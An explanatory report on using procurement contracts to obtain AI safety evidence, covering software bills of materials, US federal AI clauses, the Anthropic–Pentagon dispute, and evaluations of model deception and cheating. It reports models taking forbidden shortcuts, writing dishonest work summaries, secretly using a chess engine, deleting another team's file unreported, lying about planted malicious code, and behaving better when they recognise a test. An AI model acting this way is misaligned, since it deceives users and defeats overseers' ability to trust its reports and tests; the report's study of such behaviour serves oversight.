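The technical standard has grown stricter since the repeal. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, most of them foreign, replaced the 2021 list of minimum fields. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the number of fields rose from seven to 17. The additions include a digital signature, the name of the tool that made the file, and a code for checking that a component matches its description. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* also replaces "supplier name", which had proved ambiguous,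 with "component producer". The new list is voluntary and still does not include a check of whether an SBOM is accurate or complete.

The European Union has gone further and made SBOMs compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires anyone who makes a product with digital elements for the EU market to draw up an SBOM covering at least the components the product uses directly. The requirement takes effect on 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of global turnover, according to SafeDep's *SBOM and the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)*. FOSSA, which like SafeDep sells software for managing components, says the exact format and fields are still undecided.

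Under the EU law, a manufacturer must give its SBOM to the authorities if they make a reasoned request, but doesn't have to publish it, as the reference page *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains. A customer that wants to read it, such as a bank, will probably still need to ask for it in the contract.

The EU requirement should also last longer than the American one, because repealing an EU regulation takes new legislation. Young's policy rested on memos, and her successor ended it with a two-page memo. A private coalition doesn't depend on elections, but its members can lose interest or get a new chief executive. A disclosure clause in a three-year contract would at least remain in force until the contract ends.

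In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI SBOM, which add to the ordinary SBOM fields. SecurityWeek lists seven groups of information, including models, datasets, performance indicators and security properties. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), but a city that received such an SBOM could find out which model its chatbot runs on. A vendor can leave that information out of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

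### Why a safety finding is harder to list

Anyone with deepface's code can install it and see whether it includes version 2.5.3 of facenet-pytorch. Bhuiyan and colleagues checked their Python projects in roughly this way, and the tools often got the contents wrong even though they could be checked.

How often an AI agent exceeds its permissions depends on the test. Suppose two developers each report a violation rate of 1%, but one gave its agent 1,000 routine office tasks and the other used 1,000 tasks that its agent couldn't complete without breaking a rule. A form with a single box for the violation rate would make the two agents look equally safe, although the second faced a much harder test.

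A longer form could record the tasks and the definition of a violation, but developers and buyers would still have to agree on them. A coalition could test its standard by having two assessors examine the same model separately. If their results differed as much as the SBOM tools' lists did, it would be too early to make the standard a condition of purchase.

One of CISA's new rules would be useful for AI straight away. When an SBOM lacks required information, its author should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. An AI developer that followed the same rule would mark each missing safety result as "not tested" or "withheld". Buyers would then know which gaps to treat as bad news, even without an agreed standard test.

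## Governments as buyers of frontier models

The US government had already begun to set conditions for the AI models it buys when it dropped its software attestations in January 2026. Unlike a bank, a government can write purchasing rules for all its agencies at once, pass a law, or forbid its contractors to use a supplier in government work. Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specialises in procurement law, argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that these powers can turn a voluntary safety scheme into a requirement for any developer that wants federal business.

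### Three routes from request to requirement

The most formal of Tillipman's three routes is a statute. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, so sellers had to document how accessible their products were. Other public bodies and large companies began to demand the same documents. Sellers found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain a separate version for the government, so a law that covered only federal purchases also changed what other customers bought.

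The second route is executive policy. The president signs an order, OMB turns it into instructions, and agencies write those instructions into their contracts. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, began as OMB guidance. It soon became a practical requirement for selling them to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. Its common security baseline means that agencies don't each have to repeat the whole analysis.

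Tillipman expects schemes like this to become requirements and outlast the administrations that create them. FedRAMP did, but the software attestation lasted less than four years, perhaps because Congress never wrote it into law as it did FedRAMP.

The third route needs no new rule. An agency can give credit for safety testing when it scores bids for a single contract, or a contracting officer can consider it when judging whether a bidder is fit to do the work. A main contractor can also require safety testing from its suppliers.

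Whichever route an agency uses, it can make the condition a minimum requirement or a scored criterion. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for developers that let the government test their models before release. A developer that refuses can still win, but its bid has to score more than 10 points higher than a participating rival's on the other criteria. If testing were a minimum requirement, the agency would reject that developer's bid regardless of its other strengths.

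Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful at first because it changes what suppliers do before anyone announces a mandate. It also suits a market with few frontier developers. If they all refused to meet a floor, the agency would have to waive it or go without a frontier model, whereas a discriminator rewards the first developer that agrees.

### How a clause reaches a developer that never signs

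The GovAI Coalition's questions reached only the small companies that cities bought from. Federal contracts can reach further through flow-down clauses. The Energy Department's AI clause, for example, applies to "all subcontractors at all tiers", so a company that sells the department a chatbot must put the same duties into its contract with whoever supplies the model.

Main contractors have a reason to require documentation from model developers even when nobody orders them to. They certify that they comply with their contracts, and they can be liable under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, if a supplier's failure makes an important certification false. The law firm Fox Rothschild advises contractors to write the government's documentation requirements into their own contracts with model developers.

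The developer may not accept the government's terms. When an agency buys through a reseller, what it can learn depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, as OMB's director acknowledged in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025).

Large suppliers can also narrow a flow-down clause before it takes effect. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies buy from, published a draft AI clause. It would have imposed duties on the whole supply chain, including developers that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed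 industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely adopted that principle. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause passes the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a contractor sends an agency's documents to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI handles the data, so the clause should apply to OpenAI. If the contractor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer never sees the data and has no duties under the clause. The same could be true when a cloud company hosts the model, depending on who can see the data.

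### What the federal terms require

Four sets of federal terms now apply to AI models. All of them send information to the government rather than the public.

| Terms | What the government gets | Does it concern safety? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-26-04, December 2025 | Usage policy, model documentation and user guides, with more on request | Mostly accuracy and political neutrality |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Known limitations and risks, notice of changes and, on request, a description of adversarial tests | Partly |
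| Executive order, June 2026 | Early access to models, if the developer agrees | Yes, but only the ability to carry out cyberattacks |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Notice of weakened safeguards and the right to test the model | Partly, though most of it protects data |

The federal memo M-26-04 carries out President Trump's 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which calls for models that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies buying a language model must request at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish usage policies and system cards, so the minimum requirements probably lead them to disclose little that is new.

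An agency can ask for more if its plans for the model justify it, such as the results of bias tests, the kinds of output that safety filters block, any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government, and system prompts, which are standing instructions for how a model should behave. But Vought told agencies to limit these requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. An official who wanted the results of a biological weapons test would struggle to justify the request under this memo.

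The evidence may also be weak. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (*Prompt Governance*, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about whether such instructions reliably control a model. They warn that relying on them can create a "false sense of control". An agency that reads a prompt telling the model to be neutral still has to test whether the model is neutral.

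M-26-04 has stronger penalties than most private questionnaires. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. However, the memo exempts national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into a contract clause and adds more safety requirements. A contractor must document the system's known failure modes and give advance notice of changes to safety policies that are likely to affect its outputs. If the contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance history, which could hurt its future bids.

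On request, the contractor must also describe its red-teaming, the deliberate attempts it made before release to get the system to misbehave. This comes closest to the misbehaviour tests a bank would want, but the clause covers only information "sufficient to describe" the red-teaming performed, whereas it covers "methods and outcomes" for tests of bias and accuracy. A contractor could therefore explain how it attacked its model without revealing how often the attacks worked. The clause also excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

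GSA's clause took effect on 19 October. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, makes its answers more biased or degrades its performance. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It may be hard to tell whether a change weakens a safeguard. Anthropic advertised less intrusive safeguards as an improvement, but an agency might have seen them as weaker protection.

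GSA also reserves the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. A developer can't pick which of these tests to report, so they could be more informative than the developer's own tests. But other customers would not have access to the results.

### A classified test of frontier models

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals most directly with dangerous capabilities. In it, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models cross a threshold and become "covered frontier models". The three agencies also had to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework under which developers could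 give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, which industry had worried about. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would take part. Tillipman argues that the leading developers have little wish to refuse because they already sell to the government and want more of its business.

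Outsiders may learn very little from the tests. The government receives access under nondisclosure terms, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The threshold for the "covered" label is also secret, so a bank might find out that a model has the label but not how dangerous it had to be to get it. The label marks a model as unusually capable of causing harm, so it isn't a sign of approval.

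The government already had a more open testing programme. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office within NIST, and its predecessor have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies put the order into practice. Testing continued internally, according to Tillipman. If that is right, developers were still cooperating and the government was withholding the results.

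Some of the secrecy is justified, because a developer could train its model to do well on published test questions and a criminal could copy published attack methods. Tillipman accepts this but thinks the government could publish the general method, approve outside assessors to use it, and keep only the threat details classified. A bank would then know what a result meant without seeing the classified details.

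### When the buyer objects to the safety limits

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic refused.

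Hegseth then designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence from the court's opinion.

The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude but blocked it from punishing Anthropic more widely, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

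On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing national-security work that the department considered permitted and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

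On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse still thought a rehearing was likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give up two limits on how customers could use its model, not to disclose more about safety. A buyer coalition might use the same kind of pressure to get safety evidence, but buyers can also use it for purposes that don't favour safety.

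The dispute also shows how far a developer may go to resist. The contract was worth about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, so losing it alone would have done little damage. The designation was a much greater threat because it also affected companies that work for the Pentagon, but Anthropic still refused. A coalition of banks would pose a much weaker threat, but its request would probably be easier to grant.

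Other developers have now seen that a refusal can harm the developer that makes it. The appeals court's reasoning may also make them more cautious about what they publish. A developer that describes in detail what its model refuses to do, or how it trains the model to refuse, could give a government customer grounds to call the model unreliable.

### California and the European Union

*California's AI Transparency Stack* (Hake, 2026) describes the state as betting that the rest of the market can use the evidence it gets through procurement. California's 2024 purchasing guidelines require bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they sell, including AI from subcontractors, so a bidder that follows them has to reveal when its product relies on someone else's model. SB 53 separately requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so California can question the seller and check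 some of the answers against what the developer has published.

Few provisions in state AI contracts have so far dealt with transparency, fairness or accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of their provisions, while 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% fairness and accountability. These shares don't prove that the contracts were weak, because they don't measure how strict the provisions were. In a contract with 40 provisions, 5.3% is about two, and two strict provisions could be enough.

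The same analysis recommends requiring vendors to supply fact sheets to win or renew a contract, which would give the GovAI Coalition's form the force it lacked. It also describes cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments adopt. One good disclosure clause could then reach many small buyers that would never have negotiated it themselves, but a bad contract would spread just as easily, and some contracts last a decade or more.

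In the European Union, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for purchasing AI and updated them in March 2025. One version is for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, and follows the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. A lighter version is for other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses.

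No central authority requires agencies to include the European clauses, so they are closer to a shared questionnaire than to the American terms. However, a supplier's answers are easier to enforce in a contract than on a form. The clauses focus on the finished system and its supplier, so they leave the same gap as the GovAI Coalition's form when another company developed the model.

### What a private buyer can reuse

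The wording of GSA's clause is the easiest thing for a bank to copy. The clause combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and the right to test it. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers use the same structure at their next renewal. A bank could then test a replacement model before depending on it. Zava adds that private buyers shouldn't assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

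A public clause could also help banks ask for the same terms with less risk of a boycott case. If each bank independently adopted the Energy Department's clause, their terms would match without an agreement between them. Each bank should leave out the parts that don't concern it. For example, a test for political neutrality does little for a bank worried about an agent that moves money without permission.

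The documents themselves are harder to get. Federal agencies don't have to publish what vendors give them under these terms, and the public records law exempts confidential business information. But a bank could ask the developer for redacted copies of any safety documents it has given a government customer, such as a description of its red-teaming for the Energy Department. The developer would already have written these documents, as with the reports developers send to the EU's AI Office.

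Accessibility documents spread because other buyers could read them and ask for the same thing. The government could spread safety evidence in a similar way by adding to its contract clauses a sentence that requires vendors to offer other customers a redacted copy of whatever they give an agency. This would cost the government almost nothing, and small banks would benefit without bargaining with a developer.

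## Safety and interpretability evidence that a buyer could check

A bank that copied the Energy Department's clause would learn how hard a developer had tried to make its model misbehave, but very little about the model itself. To learn about the model, the bank would have to ask for a claim about a specific version, a count of how often that claim failed in a test, and a way for someone other than the developer to check the count.

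"The model does not deceive users" is a useful claim to start with because it matters to almost every customer. A bank, for example, could lose a lot of money if an agent reported a fraud check it never ran. A developer could support the claim in four ways, described below with rough costs.

| Evidence | What the buyer receives | Cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | A sentence or policy about honesty | Almost nothing | Describe an aim, which no test can prove false |
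| Reported results | The share of tests in which the model deceived someone | Low, if the developer has already run the tests | Run several tests and publish the best |
| Reproducible results | The tasks, transcripts and scoring rules | Thousands of dollars in model fees for each outsider who repeats the test | Train the model on the published tasks |
| Independent finding | An assessor's report | Weeks of expert time, and sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars in model use | Limit what the assessor can see |

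### From a promise to a finding

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. According to Semafor, it states that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Yet the UK's AI Security Institute found that a Claude Mythos model, during a test of its hacking skills, wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a real software developer to add it to a project. The model then lied to people that the code was an innocent mistake. A customer would struggle to hold Anthropic to the constitution, because it doesn't promise how often Claude will behave as described.

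A buyer can more easily hold a developer to a test result. Anthropic had its models summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 6.0% for Mythos 5. A bank that uses Fable 5 to write software can learn from this that its summaries need checking, but the test doesn't measure how honestly the model writes to customers. The rates also depend on what counts as dishonest. Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it, and two judges could disagree about whether that is a lie.

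The developer still chooses what to report. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. The paper attributes the lack of a report to Microsoft's interest in good publicity. A test's design can also hide problems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A test that only asks a model questions could miss an agent that misreports its own work.

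Outsiders can look for such flaws if they have the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted loopholes in a set of coding tasks so that software could detect when an agent used one. Efroni released all the tasks and the records of what the agents did. Repeating a test like this is affordable. If a bank ran 1,000 tasks on Fable 5.2, and each used 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, it would pay $4,000 for input and $2,000 for output at Anthropic's list prices.

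Repeating an experiment can change what its result means. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an experiment that tested GPT-6 Astra on its "ability to play chess" against a strong chess program. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so he added a definition that excluded them. Astra then used the engine in none of five attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the change. The definition settles whether Astra broke the rules, but it doesn't excuse Astra for never mentioning the engine in its final answers, which is closer to what a bank means by deception.

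Outsiders also need permission to test AI systems. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that developers' terms of service can deter researchers by banning reverse engineering or automatic data collection. They want developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and they want each flaw report to explain how to reproduce the flaw and how often it occurs. A bank could write permission for good-faith testing into its contract with a developer and extend it to researchers working on the bank's behalf.

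An independent assessor can examine records that no customer would see. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free model credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and excluded its own response to the incident. It had planned a two-day visit, but after the researchers questioned how it had compiled the transcripts, it invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set. An honest report based only on the first visit could have missed a lot.

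The UK AI Security Institute has also tested the claim about deception more directly, using an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skills. It treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took forbidden shortcuts, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When the institute asked them afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, so a bank shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether it followed the rules.

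Some assessments described as independent are weaker than others. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the expensive tests. The assessors could spot a badly designed test, but would probably not notice a result that OpenAI had left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three separate purposes of outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, adding an independent method and supplying missing expertise. A buyer should ask which of these purposes the assessment served and who controlled the report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a case in which evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work.

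### How developers look inside a model

All of these tests share a weakness, which is that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat and added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but any customer could run the same comparison. It shows how a model behaves when told about the test, but not how often the model works this out for itself without mentioning it.

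A developer can look inside a model for signs of problems such as deception. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations into features, each of which tends to appear with a particular idea. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic identified features associated with deception, cheating, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated system then sampled transcripts from the later part of the model's training and looked for those features.

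Researchers can also alter the features and study whether the model's behaviour changes. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic does this by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness. If a model starts lying once researchers suppress those signs, its earlier honesty probably depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

Anthropic's figures suggest that this kind of awareness is common and growing. In its automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and an AI judge scores the internal evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos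 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic examined a related kind of awareness in its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Digital Applied, about 24% of training episodes in coding exercises that were easy to cheat on contained hidden signs of awareness of being graded. The model almost never put this awareness into words. It affected how the model presented its work, for example through added hedges and a show of transparency, but not the code itself.

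### What the internal evidence leaves open

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's latest card gives little or no indication of whether test awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The published figure does allow a rough limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model deceived someone in 2% of all audits. In the worst case, it never did so in the 43% where test awareness had shaped a choice, so every deception came from the other 57%. The rate in those audits would be

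2% ÷ 0.57 = 3.5%

which is less than double the headline rate. The rate at a bank could still be higher, because the judge may have missed some of the awareness and the bank's work differs from the audits. Anthropic could replace this guesswork by publishing the two rates separately, which would give away little about how it trains its models.

A feature's label can also mislead. An earlier Anthropic system card has a section on how the model internally conflates roleplay with deception, so a "deception" feature might also activate when a model writes dialogue for a dishonest character. Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 90% of deceptive replies but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 deceptive and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of its warnings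 would be right. A bank needs the detector's error rates to interpret the number of warnings.

Finding no sign of deception proves even less, because researchers may not have identified the features that matter. A developer could also train the model not to set off a detector, which might remove the warning sign without removing the deception. Buyers should therefore ask whether the developer used the detector in training.

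### Who could check it

A customer who pays for access to Claude or GPT-6 receives text and can't see the activations that produced it. Even if the developer sent the activations, the customer would need the model itself to test whether a feature's label is accurate. The developer could also pick the one feature that supports its claim, and the customer would have no way to find the others.

An outside assessor or a government institute could do the work on the developer's premises, if allowed to run its own searches and choose which features to suppress. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can already study open-weight models this way, because their developers publish the model files. But some of those models perform badly in tests of cheating, so a bank may have the least trust in the models that are easiest to inspect.

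In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that customers might reward developers for interpretability work. He wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions, and that competitors who didn't want that to happen should invest in interpretability too. Mortgage lending is an obvious market, since the law can require a lender to give reasons for refusing a loan. Moreira Tomei and colleagues list interpretability among their subjects for standard disclosure.

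The argument is stronger for explanations than for safety. A lender needs reasons that an applicant can understand and a regulator will accept, but has no obvious need to know whether the model identified its input as a possible test. A model can also write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its decision, and a lender that couldn't tell the difference might pay just as much for it. Some research on explaining decisions would probably also help detect deception, but a buyer who cares about deception should ask specifically for evidence about it.

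Buyers should also treat a missing figure as worse than an unflattering one. Otherwise, Mythos 5.2, with its 43% figure for test awareness, would look worse than a model whose developer never measured it.

### Auditing the developer

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits that go beyond testing single models. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information, including model internals, training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would also cover models the company uses only internally, including agents like those that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

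The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. Auditors can't yet carry out the top two levels, and only the highest would let them rule out that the company had seriously deceived them, so no audit available today gives a buyer that assurance. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by the end of December, and their customers should ask what level those audits will reach.

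Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. This would suit a market in which a new model arrives every few months. They recommend that governments require audits when buying AI. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit from the demand this would create. But they are open about how much their proposal can't yet do.

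Suppliers can already get certified under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An accredited body checks that an organisation has a working management system, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for improvement. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people, and the certifier doesn't need to test the model. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but its tests still gave it no warning of the behaviour behind the 2026 break-ins. That doesn't mean the company broke the standard, because the certificate didn't cover whether its models would behave this way. A bank can use ISO 42001 to rule out a supplier with no organised way of managing AI, but it should also ask for test results.

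### Who pays the assessor

Money can influence assessors, much as the threat of fines gave banks a reason to over-report their merchants' card security. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the non-profit's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce hadn't carried out any paid evaluations and promises to disclose any it does. Readers can use this disclosure to treat a favourable report on Anthropic with more caution, though they can't tell from it whether the donations affected Transluce's work.

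Transluce follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large gaps. Its check on employment misses pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example, a satire about an evaluator who praises a company because he wants a job there, shows what the rules would permit but doesn't identify a real distorted report. He also warns that an evaluator may soften its findings to get invited back, which disclosure can't fix. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight.

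Buyers could help with both problems. If 100 of them each paid $30,000 a year, the $3 million raised would cover the cost of model use for five investigations on the scale of METR's and leave $1 million for salaries. Their contracts could also require the developer to give the assessor access next year, whatever the assessor finds this year. An assessor with guaranteed access and funding from buyers would have much less reason to please the developer.

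### Results that need no permission

Buyers can get some evidence without the developer's cooperation. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker publishes safety tests of released models, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

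The test puts each model through 25 scenarios several times and averages the results. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
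| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a bank needs to know which one its supplier uses. Small gaps near the top matter less because there are only 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. A bank should also check which scenarios a model cheated in, because the bank may not use agents for that kind of work.

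Other outside tests can give different results. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. The two tests use different tasks, and Fable's ability to recognise a test might affect its two scores differently. The gap between 4% and 50% on Gray Swan's test is large enough to affect a purchase, but one score isn't enough for a bank to choose between the leading models.

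Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the test harder to game, but outsiders can't repeat it. The company also has a commercial interest. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers testing before release, with findings they can cite in their model cards. A developer that disliked its score could hire a different tester.

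Even with these drawbacks, the tracker gives buyers some leverage. A bank could refuse to buy any model that cheats in more than 10% of Gray Swan's runs, and no developer could avoid the rule by declining to answer a questionnaire. But Gray Swan can't see a developer's incident records or the inside of a closed model, so buyers still need contracts to get that information.

### A requirement to put in the contract

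The proposed requirement below is for a bank whose AI agents can access its own systems. Each item specifies what the developer must produce and what the bank should do if it doesn't receive it.

| Item | Evidence | Audience | When to update it | Remedy if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misbehaviour rates | Counts of runs in which the agent deceived someone or exceeded its permissions, the total number of runs, the safeguards in use, and an older model's score on the same test | Public | Each new version or change of safeguards | The bank may keep the old version at the same price |
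| 2. Means of repeating the test | Sample tasks, transcripts, scoring rules and permission to publish a repeat | Public, with dangerous details removed | Each change to the test | The bank treats the rates as unverified and withholds part of its fee |
| 3. Effect of test awareness | Misbehaviour rates with and without internal signs of awareness, and the detector's error rates | Full data to an assessor, the rates to the public | Each major model | The bank may restrict the agent and reduce its minimum spend |
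| 4. Independent assessment | The assessor's findings, access, funding and any limits on its work | Full report to the developer's board, a summary to the public | Yearly, and after a major model or serious incident | The bank may leave without penalty |
| 5. Incident notice | What happened, which versions were involved, and what customers should change | Customers within 72 hours, the public within 30 days | Each incident, including old ones found later | The bank may suspend use and payment |
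| 6. Corrections | Any safety conclusion the developer has withdrawn or changed, with the reason | Public | Each change | The bank may reopen the contract |

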